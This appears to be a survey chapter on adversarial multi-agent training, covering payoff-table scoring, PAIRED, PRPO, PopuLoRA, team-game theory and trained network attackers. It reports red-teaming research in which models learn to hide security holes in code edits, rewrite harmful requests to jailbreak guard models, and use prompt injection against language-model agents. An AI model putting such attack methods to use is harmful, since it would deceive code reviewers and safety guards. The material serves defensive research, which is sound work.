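Whether scoring every attacker against every defender takes more work than training them depends on how much training each policy needs. Suppose each pairing in the Red Team Game took 200 conversations to score. Going from 15 to 16 policies on each side would add 31 pairings, or 6,200 conversations, while training the two new policies would take about 40,000. Scoring the new pairings would take more conversations than training the new policies only once each side had around 100 policies. Scoring can overtake training with fewer policies when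 training is quick and each test is slow, as can happen in a realistic simulation of a computer network.

In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) tried to avoid playing most of the pairings. Their program uses a model to predict the missing payoffs, then simulates the pairings whose payoffs are both uncertain and likely to affect the equilibrium. They tested it in two artificial games, growing each side from 3 policies to 14, and measured exploitability as a fraction of the range of possible payoffs.

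| Method | Episodes used | Exploitability, simple game | Exploitability, Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict and choose | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Choose at random, with no prediction model | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Fill the whole table | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

In the simple game, using a third of the episodes gave a result at least as good as using the full table, and the small difference could be due to chance. In Blotto, the full table was clearly better.

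The number of policies in the equilibrium explains the difference. An entry can affect whether a player wants to switch only if it involves a policy that the other side actually uses. If the equilibrium uses s of the n attackers and t of the m defenders, the entries that matter number

$$ms+nt-st$$

With 21 policies on each side, the table has 441 entries, but only those involving at least one policy in use are needed. That is 80 entries when each side uses two policies, as in the simple game, and 360 when each side uses 12, as in Blotto. When a game requires mixing many policies, most of the table is therefore needed.

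Lanier and colleagues also tested the method on two simulations of network defence. In one, the attacker breaks into computers; in the other, the computers are language-model agents and the attacker uses prompt injection. In both, the method reached the lowest exploitability at the smallest budgets. With the language-model agents, simulating one well-chosen entry was as effective as simulating four chosen at random. These tests used fixed sets of six or seven policies per side and measured exploitability only within those sets. They show that choosing entries well can reduce the simulation needed, but not whether a larger population would defend the network better against a new attacker.

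The program could also save money by skipping policies that look like copies of ones already in the table. Lanier and colleagues prove that this is unsafe if the program judges similarity from a fixed set of test situations. Two policies can behave identically in every test situation and completely differently elsewhere, and only playing the games would reveal the difference. For example, two attackers might write the same messages to every test chatbot, while one of them has a much stronger attack that it uses only when a chatbot mentions a certain tool.

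The proof concerns a program that chooses entries by a fixed rule, using only the test behaviour and the results so far. Suppose the set of attackers includes a true copy of a weak one, and the program never plays the copy. If the copy is replaced with a dangerous attacker that behaves the same way in the tests, the program has the same information as before, so it makes the same choices and never detects the danger.

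Lanier and colleagues address this by choosing some of the entries at random. In a table of 14 attackers and 14 defenders, ten random checks have a little over a 50% chance of including any particular attacker.

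## Scoring agents against others on their own side

Leagues and PSRO use extra agents as opponents, but an extra agent can also attempt the same task as another agent on its side so that their scores can be compared. A defender that scores 0.3 may be weak, or it may have faced an attack that no defender could withstand. A second defender's score against the same attack helps distinguish these cases. Researchers have used such comparisons to change what an agent is rewarded for and to make an unchanged reward easier to learn from.

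### Paying only for tasks that someone can solve

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) added a second solver to stop an attacker from setting impossible tasks. Their attacker builds a maze by placing a start, a goal and up to 50 walls on a 13-by-13 grid. The defender has to reach the goal but sees only nearby squares. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's return, the attacker can do no better than wall off the goal. The defender then fails whatever it does and has nothing to learn from.

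Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), sends the defender and a second solver into the same maze. Write ω for the maze, θ for the defender and θ′ for the second solver. The attacker's reward is

$$h(\theta',\omega)-h(\theta,\omega)$$

This difference is called regret, because it estimates how much better the defender could have done. The second solver has the same task as the defender but is effectively the attacker's ally, since its success raises the attacker's score. In an impossible maze both solvers score zero, so the attacker does too.

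In these mazes, an agent that reaches the goal on step M of at most T earns 1 − 0.9M/T, and an agent that never reaches it earns 0. With T = 250, four mazes might turn out like this:

| Maze | Second solver | Defender | Attacker's reward, no second solver | Attacker's reward, PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 steps, 0.856 | 50 steps, 0.82 | −0.82 | 0.036 |
| Moderate | 50 steps, 0.82 | Fails, 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
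| Hard | 200 steps, 0.28 | Fails, 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Impossible | Fails, 0 | Fails, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the second solver, the attacker would earn no more reward for a moderate maze than for an impossible one. PAIRED gives the attacker the highest reward for the easiest maze that the defender fails and the second solver completes. Once the defender learns to solve that maze, the reward for it falls to almost zero, and the attacker has to find a harder one.

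Dennis and colleagues tested the trained defenders on layouts designed by people. PAIRED's defenders reached the goal in 40% of attempts at a labyrinth and 18% of attempts at a large maze. Defenders trained against an ordinary attacker succeeded in 10% and 0% of attempts, and those trained on randomly placed walls never reached the goal in either.

They also tried drawing an ordinary attacker and a defender from populations for each episode, with three of each in the best version. These defenders learned to solve mazes only about as complex as those made by placing walls at random. Adding attackers did not fix the problem, because all three still had the same incentive to build impossible mazes. The extra solver had fixed it by changing the attacker's reward.

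The method also worked on the one-legged Hopper robot, where the attacker applied twisting forces to the joints. Over 300 rounds of training, the limit on these forces rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength. An ordinary attacker then drove the robot's return to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's attacker kept the task possible. Regret might therefore replace the strength limits that researchers set by hand in other robotics experiments.

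### When the second solver does not help

Agents trained with PAIRED can still become passive. Suppose both solvers have learned to stand still and the attacker builds only impossible mazes. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither solver can gain by moving, and the attacker cannot gain by building a solvable maze, which both solvers would also fail.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the defender minimises its worst-case regret at equilibrium, but their proof assumes that the attacker and the second solver choose their best response together. This assumption rules out the passive case, because the two could jointly switch to a solvable maze and its solution. In training they learn separately, so they may not find this switch.

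Something like this may have happened when Dennis and colleagues had the attacker build its mazes by choosing the content of every square in turn. The longest routes the solvers learned averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual method. They suspect that the attacker's first, random mazes were mostly impossible, so it had no regret to learn from.

Dennis and colleagues also worried that a second solver could get stuck and limit the attacker, so they replaced it with a population. Every member attempted the maze, and the attacker earned the difference between the best score and the average. In a version that needed less computation, there were two agents, and whichever was currently better acted as the second solver. Both versions beat the ordinary attacker, but they learned to solve less complex mazes than PAIRED and did worse on the human-designed layouts. The researchers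 think this is because the attacker no longer had a fixed ally to coordinate with.

Regret is also difficult to measure. To reduce noise, the program takes the second solver's best score over several attempts and subtracts the defender's average score, which can reward the attacker for luck. If both solvers score 0.82 on half their attempts and 0 on the rest, and each makes four attempts, the expected best score is about 0.77 and the average is 0.41. The attacker then receives a reward of 0.36 even though the solvers are equally good. This may do little harm, since a maze that an agent solves half the time is useful practice, but the difference no longer measures how much the defender could improve.

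The original algorithm also trained the solvers on regret, so each lost reward when the other did well. They learned to solve more complex mazes when each was trained on its own return, possibly because the other solver's luck made regret noisy. However, the solvers tested on human-designed layouts had been trained on regret. A follow-up, *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), describes PAIRED as training each solver on its own return and only the attacker on regret.

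### How PRPO uses peers

Pahwa and colleagues, whose attackers hide security holes in software edits, also compare agents on identical tasks, but they leave each agent's reward alone. Their method is called Peer-Relative Policy Optimization (PRPO). Its four attackers and four defenders are adapters on one frozen 7-billion-parameter coding model. A round of training has five steps:

1. The program chooses a programming job in a bookmark-manager application and a kind of security hole to hide in it. In 30% of rounds, the edit must contain no hole.
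2. It draws two of the four attackers, and each writes an edit for the same job.
3. It checks each edit by running it, and an edit that fails scores zero.
4. All four defenders, which stay frozen during this step, review the valid edits. Each attacker's return is 1 minus the defenders' average confidence in the correct verdict, and its advantage is that return minus its peer's.
5. The attackers are then frozen while two defenders review the same stored edit and learn from the difference between their own returns.

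Using confidence avoids ties. With yes-or-no votes from four defenders, an edit could get only five scores, and two attackers with the same score would both have an advantage of zero.

Two attackers that both fail the checks in step 3 also tie, so the pair gives no training signal. At the start of training, 70% of edits passed, so this happened in at least 0.3², or 9%, of pairs. The 70% pass rate depended on a supervised warm-up that taught the model to write valid edits. Without the warm-up, only 6% of edits passed, so about 88% of pairs gave no signal. The defender trained without the warm-up was less accurate than one that had the warm-up and no reinforcement learning.

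Every 50 rounds, the program removes the weakest attacker and the weakest defender. It ranks the agents on each side by their results plus a bonus for differing from their most similar peer. For example, attackers can differ in whether they spread an edit over several files or present it as a bug fix. Each replacement is either a slightly altered copy of a strong survivor or a blend of two survivors. A run of 1,000 rounds has 20 replacements on each side.

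### Easy and hard assignments

Suppose attackers A and B both receive the same two assignments, one easy and one hard. Each return can be compared with a global baseline, which is the average return over all assignments (here 0.5), or with a matched baseline, which is the other attacker's return on the same assignment.

| Attacker | Assignment | Return | Advantage, global baseline | Advantage, matched baseline |
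|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| B | Easy | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| A | Hard | 0.3 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| B | Hard | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Although A wrote the better edit both times, the global baseline makes B's edit on the easy assignment more likely and A's edit on the hard one less likely. These errors would average out over a long enough run, but they waste training. The matched baseline gives A credit both times.

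A peer's return is a noisy comparison, however. Write an agent's return as Rᵢ = d + εᵢ, where d is the part that depends on the assignment and εᵢ is everything else. Subtracting the peers' average removes d but adds the average of m − 1 other noise terms. Let σ² be the variance of returns and ρ the correlation between peers' returns, which is the share of the variance that comes from d. Each noise term then has variance (1 − ρ)σ², and the advantage has variance

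$$\operatorname{Var}(A_i)=\sigma^2(1-\rho)\left(1+\frac{1}{m-1}\right)=\sigma^2(1-\rho)\,\frac{m}{m-1}$$

A constant baseline would give a variance of σ², so the matched baseline is less noisy only when ρ is greater than 1/m, which is 1/2 for two peers and 1/4 for four.

Pahwa and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60, a little above the break-even point for two peers. With two peers, the formula predicts a 20% drop in variance, and they observed 23%. With four, it predicts 47%, and they observed 39%. Going from two peers to four doubled the number of edits tested per assignment and raised accuracy on the training application only from 87.0% to 87.4%.

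### Why a baseline leaves incentives alone

Subtracting a peer's return looks like a reward for beating the peer. But a baseline b that does not depend on the agent's own action leaves the average update unchanged, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Each agent therefore still learns to raise its own return. The condition holds in PRPO because the two attackers write separately and face frozen defenders. Neither can affect the other's score, and neither can free-ride because they share no reward. The proof does not cover the steps in which PRPO, like many algorithms, rescales and limits its updates.

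A reward for rank would change what the agents learn. Suppose an attacker's peer always scores 0.6. The attacker can also score 0.6 every time, or it can gamble on a trick that scores 0.7 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.42. With the peer's score as a baseline, the gamble has an average advantage of −0.18 and the safe choice has 0, so training favours the safe choice. If the attacker instead earned +1 for beating its peer, 0 for a tie and −1 for losing, the gamble would average +0.2 and the safe choice would still earn 0, so training would favour the gamble despite its lower average score.

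The subtraction changes the attacker's incentive in PAIRED, where the attacker's choice of maze affects both solvers' scores, but not in PRPO, where an attacker's edit affects only that attacker's score.

PRPO's replacement step brings back some competition, since an agent survives by outranking its peers. Individual updates do not reward an agent for outlasting the others, but the 20 replacements still favour agents that do.

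### What the equal-budget comparison isolates

Pahwa and colleagues tested the defenders on the training application and on four unseen applications in other programming languages. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed edits caught and the share of sound edits approved. A defender that flags everything therefore scores 50%. Every version in the table except the first had a budget of 2,000 attacker edits.

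| Training | Training application | Unseen applications |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised warm-up only | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| Single pair | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Four independent pairs, majority vote | 83.2% | 62.2% |
| Population, each agent compared with its own second attempt | 83.8% | 62.4% |
| Population, global baseline | 85.4% | 62.5% |
| Full method | 87.0% | 64.8% |

On unseen applications, the full method beat the single pair by 3.4 points. The population with a global baseline accounted for 1.1 of those points, and the matched baseline accounted for the other 2.3. On the training application, the population contributed 4.4 points and the matched baseline contributed 1.6. So most of the gain from the population alone did not carry over to new software.

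Some of the 1.1-point gap could come from selection, because the researchers tested the highest-rated of the four defenders in each population, while a single pair has only one defender. The gap is also smaller than the variation between runs, about 1.5 points, although comparing runs with the same random seed reduces that noise.

The four independent pairs show how much extra agents help when the pairs don't interact. Their majority vote beat the single pair by 0.8 points, but it needs four models to review every edit. The full method did 2.6 points better with one model, so its advantage doesn't come only from polling several defenders.

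The version in which each agent attempted each assignment twice tests whether the comparison needs a peer. An agent's two attempts correlated at 0.78, so by the formula they give a less noisy baseline than two peers do. Accuracy was nevertheless 2.4 points lower than with peers. Pahwa and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of different assignments each attacker saw within the budget, which was 250 with repeated attempts and 500 in the full method. The gap shrank from 3.5 points to 1.2 as the budget grew, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

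The comparison lacks an important control, a single pair that makes two attempts at each assignment and compares them, much as GRPO does in chatbot training. The single pair tested used a global baseline instead. With 2,000 edits, the control's attacker would have seen 1,000 assignments twice each, so coverage would have been less of a problem than it was for the population. Without this control, it is unclear how much of the 3.4 points required several agents.

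Training the attackers mattered at least as much as using several agents. With frozen attackers, the defender reached 60.8% on unseen applications, 4.0 points below the full method. Pahwa and colleagues write that freezing the attackers eliminates the gain over supervised training, but 1.5 points of the full method's 5.5-point gain remain.

More varied training material also helped. Adding six applications and five kinds of security hole raised the full method's accuracy on unseen applications from 64.8% to 67.6%. This 2.8-point gain was nearly as large as the gain over the single pair. Even the best of these reviewers would raise many false alarms. On the training application, the full method caught 84% of flawed edits but also flagged 10% of sound ones. At those rates, if only 1% of real edits were flawed, about 92% of its alerts would be false.

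A harder test, using a 9-billion-parameter model, gave the same ranking. The defender had to search whole repositories for 172 known security flaws and identify where each one began and took effect. After training on the one application, the single pair found 14 flaws, the population with a global baseline found 16, and the full method found 18. These differences are too small to add much evidence for either the population or the matched baseline.

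### Keeping the agents different

When Pahwa and colleagues removed both the replacements and the diversity bonus, accuracy on unseen applications fell by 1.2 points to 63.6%. The attackers were less varied, covering 3.2 of six concealment features instead of 5.4. Training also collapsed more often, in 5 of 12 runs instead of 1. In the collapsed runs, an attacker kept using one strategy, a defender gave nearly every edit the same verdict, or the updates stopped working properly.

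The correlation between peers rose from 0.60 to 0.86, which according to the formula should have made the advantages much less noisy. Near-copies make good baselines because they do almost equally well on each assignment, but their opponents learn less from them. The formula's noise estimate therefore doesn't predict how good the resulting agents will be.

How replacements were made hardly mattered. Copying a strong survivor without altering or blending it lowered performance by 0.3 points, which could be chance. The benefit apparently came from the pressure to stay different, but the experiment removed the replacements and the bonus together, so either could be responsible.

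All these runs had four agents per role, and Pahwa and colleagues did not try more. Four attackers sharing 2,000 edits write 500 each, but sixteen would write only 125 each. Larger comparison groups also bring diminishing returns, since at a correlation of 0.60 no number of peers could reduce the variance by more than 60%.

### The same method against jailbreaks

Pahwa and colleagues also trained a guard, a model that screens requests before a chatbot sees them. The attackers rewrote harmful requests, and an attack succeeded if it got past the guards and the frozen chatbot gave a harmful reply. The final test used 1,725 prompts from WildGuardTest, an existing collection in which about half the prompts are innocent. The table gives successful attacks as a share of all the prompts, and refusals as a share of the innocent prompts in XSTest.

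| Guard | Attack success | Innocent prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| Supervised warm-up only | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Single pair | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Four independent pairs | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| Population, global baseline | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Full method | 4.6% | 3.8% |

Here, the population accounts for 2.3 points of the improvement and the matched baseline for 1.3. Refusals of innocent prompts hardly changed, so the guards did not improve by becoming passive.

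One possible reason is that a single pair missed more of the available attacks. It used 3.1 of the six jailbreak families on average, while the population used 5.4. However, four independent pairs achieved 1.8 points of the 2.3-point reduction in attack success. Training the agents together lowered attack success by only another 0.5 points, although it also removed the need to run four guards.

The evidence for the matched baseline is weaker here because peers' returns correlated at 0.57, with a confidence interval (0.48 to 0.65) that includes the break-even value of 0.5. The variance still fell by 17%, close to the predicted 14%, and the improvement from 5.9% to 4.6% was statistically significant (p = 0.041).

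The test prompts existed before the guards did, so they provide little evidence of how well a finished guard would resist an attacker that adapts to it. The attackers from training provide some evidence, since their prompts succeeded 9.3% of the time against the final guard and 18.6% against a guard that had trained with a frozen attacker. But the final guard had trained against those same attackers, and the humanoid robot experiments showed that a newly trained attacker can do far better than a familiar one.

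### Putting the population in the reward

Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026), in *PopuLoRA*, also train populations of adapters on a frozen coding model, but they use them differently. "Teachers" write programming problems and "students" solve them. A teacher acts much like PAIRED's attacker, because it earns more when the student it meets fails. If the student solves a share s of its attempts, the teacher's reward is

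$$R=\begin{cases}1-s & \text{if } s>0\\ 0 & \text{if } s=0\end{cases}$$

and it is −1 if the problem is invalid. Like PAIRED, this pays nothing for impossible problems, but it does so without a second solver. The drawback is that a hard but solvable problem also earns nothing if the student happens to fail every time.

Students make eight attempts at each problem. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the teacher's expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This is highest when p is about 0.26, so the rule favours problems that the student solves roughly a quarter of the time.

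A teacher's reward therefore depends on which student it meets. If a strong student solves a problem 25% of the time and a weak student solves it 75% of the time, the teacher receives 0.75 with the strong student and 0.25 with the weak one. The program reduces this effect by favouring evenly matched pairs. In PRPO, the opponents' strength cancels out of the comparison because peers face the same frozen opponents. PopuLoRA compares teachers with each other only every ten updates, when it replaces the lowest-rated quarter of each population.

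Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared populations with a single adapter that both wrote and solved problems. The single adapter drifted towards problems it could easily solve, and by step 100 some only required multiplying a number by three. The populations kept producing harder problems. The table gives average scores on three coding tests and seven mathematics tests. Where the roles were separate, the scores are for the students.

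| Training | Adapters | Coding | Mathematics | All ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter in both roles | 1 | 54.5% | 37.1% | 42.3% |
| One teacher, one student | 2 | 57.1% | 40.4% | 45.4% |
| Four teachers, four students | 8 | 58.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| Eight teachers, eight students | 16 | 56.8% | 36.4% | 42.5% |

Almost all the improvement came from separating the two roles, as Creus Castanyer and colleagues acknowledge. Going from one pair to four raised the overall average by 0.1 points. Four pairs did better at coding only because of LiveCodeBench, where the score rose from 17.3% to 27.4%, and did slightly worse on the other two coding tests. The run with eight pairs had only half as many updates, so its lower scores are not evidence that eight is too many.

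This test also favored the population, because each of its adapters received as much training as the lone adapter did. Four pairs had four times the total training of one pair. Training time increased by much less, because all the adapters share the frozen model. Training eight adapters took 80 hours on the same machine, compared with 61 for one.

PopuLoRA's agents use their own attempts at the same prompt as a baseline, not their peers' attempts. Its single pair is therefore close to the control missing from Pahwa and colleagues' comparison, and in PopuLoRA a population added almost nothing on average. The tasks are too different to settle how such a pair would do at finding security holes, but the result makes such a pair the most useful version to test next.

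## Several attackers or defenders acting in the same episode

Members of a team can affect one another's scores, unlike the peers in PRPO. For example, two winds pushing a robot at the same time may add up or cancel out, so team members have to coordinate their choices, which members of a population never need to do. Team members also usually share a reward, so some of them can end up doing nothing.

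### Two teammates and a coin

Suppose two teammates and an adversary each secretly pick 0 or 1, and the team scores 1 if all three picks match and 0 otherwise. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, works through this game with pennies. If both teammates always pick 0, the adversary picks 1 and they score nothing, so they have to randomise. Let p and q be the probabilities that they pick 0. The adversary picks whichever number they are less likely to agree on, so the score they can guarantee is

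$$\min\{\,pq,\ (1-p)(1-q)\,\}$$

The product of the two terms is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller term is at most 1/4. The teammates reach 1/4 by each flipping a fair coin. Their picks then differ half the time, and when they differ, the teammates score nothing whatever the adversary does.

If the teammates see the same coin flip and the adversary does not, they can both pick 0 on heads and 1 on tails. They then match the adversary half the time, for a score of 1/2. They cannot guarantee more, because the adversary can flip a coin too. Farina points out that the teammates do not need to communicate for this. They could each seed a random number generator from the same clock.

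A training program can coordinate a team's random choices by giving every member the same random number at the start of an episode. Without it, two equally strong winds that independently choose north or south with equal probability cancel each other in half of all episodes. A population does not have this problem because only one of its members acts in each episode.

### Equilibria that trap a team

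In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its action alone, but two teammates may be able to gain by changing together. Suppose both teammates always pick 0 and the adversary always picks 1, so the team scores 0. If one teammate switches to 1, its partner is still on 0 and the score stays at 0. The adversary has no reason to change either, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Learning stalls here because neither teammate can change the reward by acting alone. A team can therefore become passive even when an achievable change of plan would help it.

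*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced a stricter standard, the team-maxmin equilibrium, in which teammates randomise independently and choose the strategies that give the highest guaranteed score. This is the best Nash equilibrium for the team, and in the matching game it is the pair of fair coins that guarantees 1/4. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, note that it always exists and is almost always unique. They recommend it for security problems in which one organisation controls several units that cannot communicate. No fast method is known for finding or even approximating it in general.

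### What independent choices cost

The minimax theorem implies that it does not matter which side of a two-player zero-sum game commits to its mixed strategy first. The order does matter in the matching game, where teammates who commit first can guarantee only 1/4. If the adversary commits first, both teammates can pick the number it is more likely to choose and score at least 1/2. The difference of 1/4 is the duality gap.

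Schulman and Vazirani (2017), in *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*, worked out how large the gap can get when two teams of k players compete. If each player has two actions and scores lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible gap is

$$2\,(1-2^{\,1-k})$$

This is 0 for single players, 1 for teams of two and 1.5 for teams of three. It approaches 2, the full range of scores, as teams get larger.

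Their proof also limits how much a team can lose by acting independently. For any coordinated plan, k independent teammates can play every combination of actions at least 2¹⁻ᵏ times as often as the plan does. If scores cannot be negative, they therefore keep at least that fraction of the coordinated score. The matching game, extended so that every teammate has to match, gives exactly this fraction:

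| Teammates | Guaranteed score, separate coins | Guaranteed score, shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/2 |

In this example, each new teammate is one more agent that has to match the others. Larger teams are not always worse, since a second wind or a second network defender may add something useful. But when a plan needs everyone to take part, a shared coin becomes more valuable as the team grows.

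### Why team games are harder to solve

Computer scientists have also studied how long it takes to find any Nash equilibrium when teammates randomise independently. The time depends on who the team plays against. In the table, ε is the most that any player could still gain by changing only its own strategy.

| Sides | Very small ε | Time polynomial in the game's size and 1/ε |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | Fast | Yes |
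| Team against one | CLS-complete | Yes |
| Team against several independent adversaries | At least as hard as against one | Yes |
| Team against team | PPAD-complete | No, unless every PPAD problem is easy |

CLS and PPAD are classes of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method, and a complete problem is as hard as any in its class. In *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) proved that finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete even when only two players face one. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026), by the same researchers, proves that with two players against two the problem is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as in a game with no zero-sum structure.

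The third row comes from *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026). The adversaries are like poachers in the same park who each care only about the rangers' actions and their own. The paper's bound on the number of rounds grows with 1/ε⁴, so halving the error ε can take 16 times as many rounds. For a team of defenders, several attackers who work alone are therefore easier to handle, in this sense, than attackers who depend on one another.

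These are worst-case results, and they assume that teammates cannot coordinate. If one controller chooses for the whole team, the game has two players again and the minimax theorem applies. But the controller may then have too many joint actions to handle easily, since five members with ten actions each have 100,000.

*Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2024) gives a method for reaching an approximate equilibrium when a team faces one adversary over many steps. In each round, the adversary learns a near-best response, and then every teammate adjusts its own policy independently. However, the method is only guaranteed to find some Nash equilibrium, which could be as bad for the team as the one that scores 0 in the matching game.

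Standard learning methods can fail even in a tiny game when both sides are teams. *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2021) describes a game between two teams of two, in which each player chooses heads or tails. If teammates make the same choice on both teams, the teams play ordinary matching pennies for one point. If teammates make the same choice on only one team, that team wins ω, a fixed amount between 0 and 1, from the other. The only Nash equilibrium is for all four players to flip fair coins.

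Suppose the members of one pair choose heads with probabilities 1/2 + a and 1/2 + b, while their opponents flip fair coins. The pair agrees with probability 1/2 + 2ab, and its expected score is 2ωab. If one member leans slightly towards heads, the other gains by leaning the same way, which gives the first a reason to lean further. Learning therefore pushes the teammates away from the equilibrium and makes them more predictable, so the other pair can exploit them more easily.

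Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that four common gradient methods fail to settle from almost any starting point, including variants that settle in simple two-player zero-sum games. They also design a method that settles by pulling the players towards a slowly updated estimate of the equilibrium, but they guarantee this only under certain conditions and when training starts close enough to the equilibrium.

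### Idle teammates

A team member can also become idle even when the team would do better if it acted. Suppose two network defenders each have an independent 60% chance of stopping an attack if they act. One active defender stops 60% of attacks and two stop 84%. The team gains 1 point for stopping an attack and loses 0.2 for each active defender, because the defender's work interrupts ordinary users. The team averages 0.40 points with one active defender and 0.44 with two, so both should act.

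If the defenders split the value of a stopped attack but each loses 0.2 from its own score when it acts, the second defender gets 0.42 − 0.2 = 0.22 by acting and 0.30 by staying idle, so it does better by free-riding on the first. The first defender's score would fall from 0.10 to 0 if it stopped acting, so the arrangement can last.

Giving both defenders the team's whole score removes this incentive, but it leaves a weak training signal. The second defender's effort raises the average score by only 0.04, while the score varies by a full point depending on whether the attack succeeds. The problem is worse early in training, when an unskilled defender may restart the wrong machines and lower the score. The updates then teach it to do nothing while its partner keeps the reward high, which researchers call the lazy-agent problem. A reward that favours refusing can also make defenders passive,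 but that is a separate cause. Adding teammates makes the lazy-agent problem more likely, because each new one has less left to contribute.

A difference reward gives each agent only the part of the team's score that depends on it. Write G for the team's score, a for everyone's actions, a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except agent i, and c for doing nothing. Then

$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i},\,c)$$

Like a peer baseline, the subtracted term does not depend on what agent i did, so it leaves the agent's incentives unchanged. The table compares the three kinds of reward for defenders A and B when they stop an attack, leaving out the penalties for acting.

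| How they stopped it | Shared reward (A, B) | Individual reward (A, B) | Difference reward (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stopped it while B was idle | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A stopped it first, but B would have done so too | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A traced the attacker and B blocked it, and neither could have done it alone | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

If each defender is rewarded only for the attacks it blocks, defender A has no reason to trace attackers for defender B. The difference reward gives A a reason, because it measures how much the team's reward depends on A's action. An idle defender receives nothing. When either defender could have stopped an attack alone, neither gets credit for stopping it. But if both then stop acting, the next attack gets through, and a defender that blocks the one after it alone would again receive a reward of 1.

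Difference rewards help most in large teams. If ten members' contributions add up and vary independently, the other nine account for 90% of the variation in the score each member learns from, and a difference reward removes that 90%. However, calculating the reward requires working out what would have happened without each member. For a team of four, this takes four extra simulations per episode or a model that predicts their results.

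### Hide-and-seek

The best-known experiment with two learning teams is OpenAI's hide-and-seek from 2019, by Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a simulated space containing boxes and ramps, which they could push and lock in place. The hiders had the first 40% of each episode to prepare. At each step, every hider earned +1 if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Because every hider was penalized when any one of them was seen, each had an incentive to protect the others.

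The game went through six phases. At first the seekers chased the hiders. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps away. At about 380 million, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders eventually learned to lock every box before building.

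These teams stayed active and learned more than one strategy despite sharing a reward, though they needed an enormous amount of practice. But the main run mixed team sizes at random, so it does not show what a second or third member added. Much of the variety may have come from training against an opponent that was also learning, as it did for chatbot attackers trained by self-play.

Hill (2025) tested the learning opponent directly in *Co-Evolving Complexity*. Four defenders with different special abilities guarded one end of a ten-lane grid, while a single attacker designed units and sent them down the lanes. The defenders shared a policy and a goal but could not message each other. Hill counted how often they spread out to cover several threats or converged on one lane to shoot the same target.

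| Behaviour, share of episodes | Both sides learned | Only this side learned, against random opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders spread out | 92.6% | 13.2% |
| Defenders concentrated their fire | 81.4% | 9.3% |
| Attacker threatened both sides at once | 94.0% | 13.7% |
| Attacker shielded one unit with another | 98.2% | 21.2% |

The defenders coordinated far more when the attacker was also learning. But they may have spread out more only because the trained attacker threatened both sides more often. Hill did not test the two groups of defenders against the same attacker. The experiment shows that a team can learn to coordinate against a learning attacker, but because the team always had four members, it does not show whether four defenders are better than one.

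### Breaking a team of network defenders

CAGE 4 is a simulated network-defence task in which several defenders (blue agents) protect different parts of an organisation's network. Each sees only part of the network, and they share a reward that falls when attacks disrupt the network's ordinary users. Researchers have mostly tested such defenders against scripted attackers. *TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) instead trained an attacker against them.

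The attacker in Masukawa and colleagues' work is a language model with 7 billion parameters. It reads a summary of earlier attacks and writes a plan, which a second, frozen model turns into a program. The program attacks a frozen team of defenders, and the planner is trained with GRPO, using a reward based on how far the attack got. All the attacking agents in the network run the same program, so several act at once but follow one plan. The researchers trained a separate planner for each defence. They also tried a conventional reinforcement-learning attacker, which chose its actions one step at a time.

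The table shows the defenders' returns, where lower is worse. CyberWheel, in the last row, is another network simulation with a single defender and a different scoring scale.

| Defence | Scripted attacker | Conventional learned attacker | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4, graph-based | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| CAGE 4, hierarchical (H-MARL 3) | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| CAGE 4, hierarchical (H-MARL 4) | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
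| CAGE 4, independent learners | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |
| CyberWheel, one defender | 4,575 | −66 | 36 |

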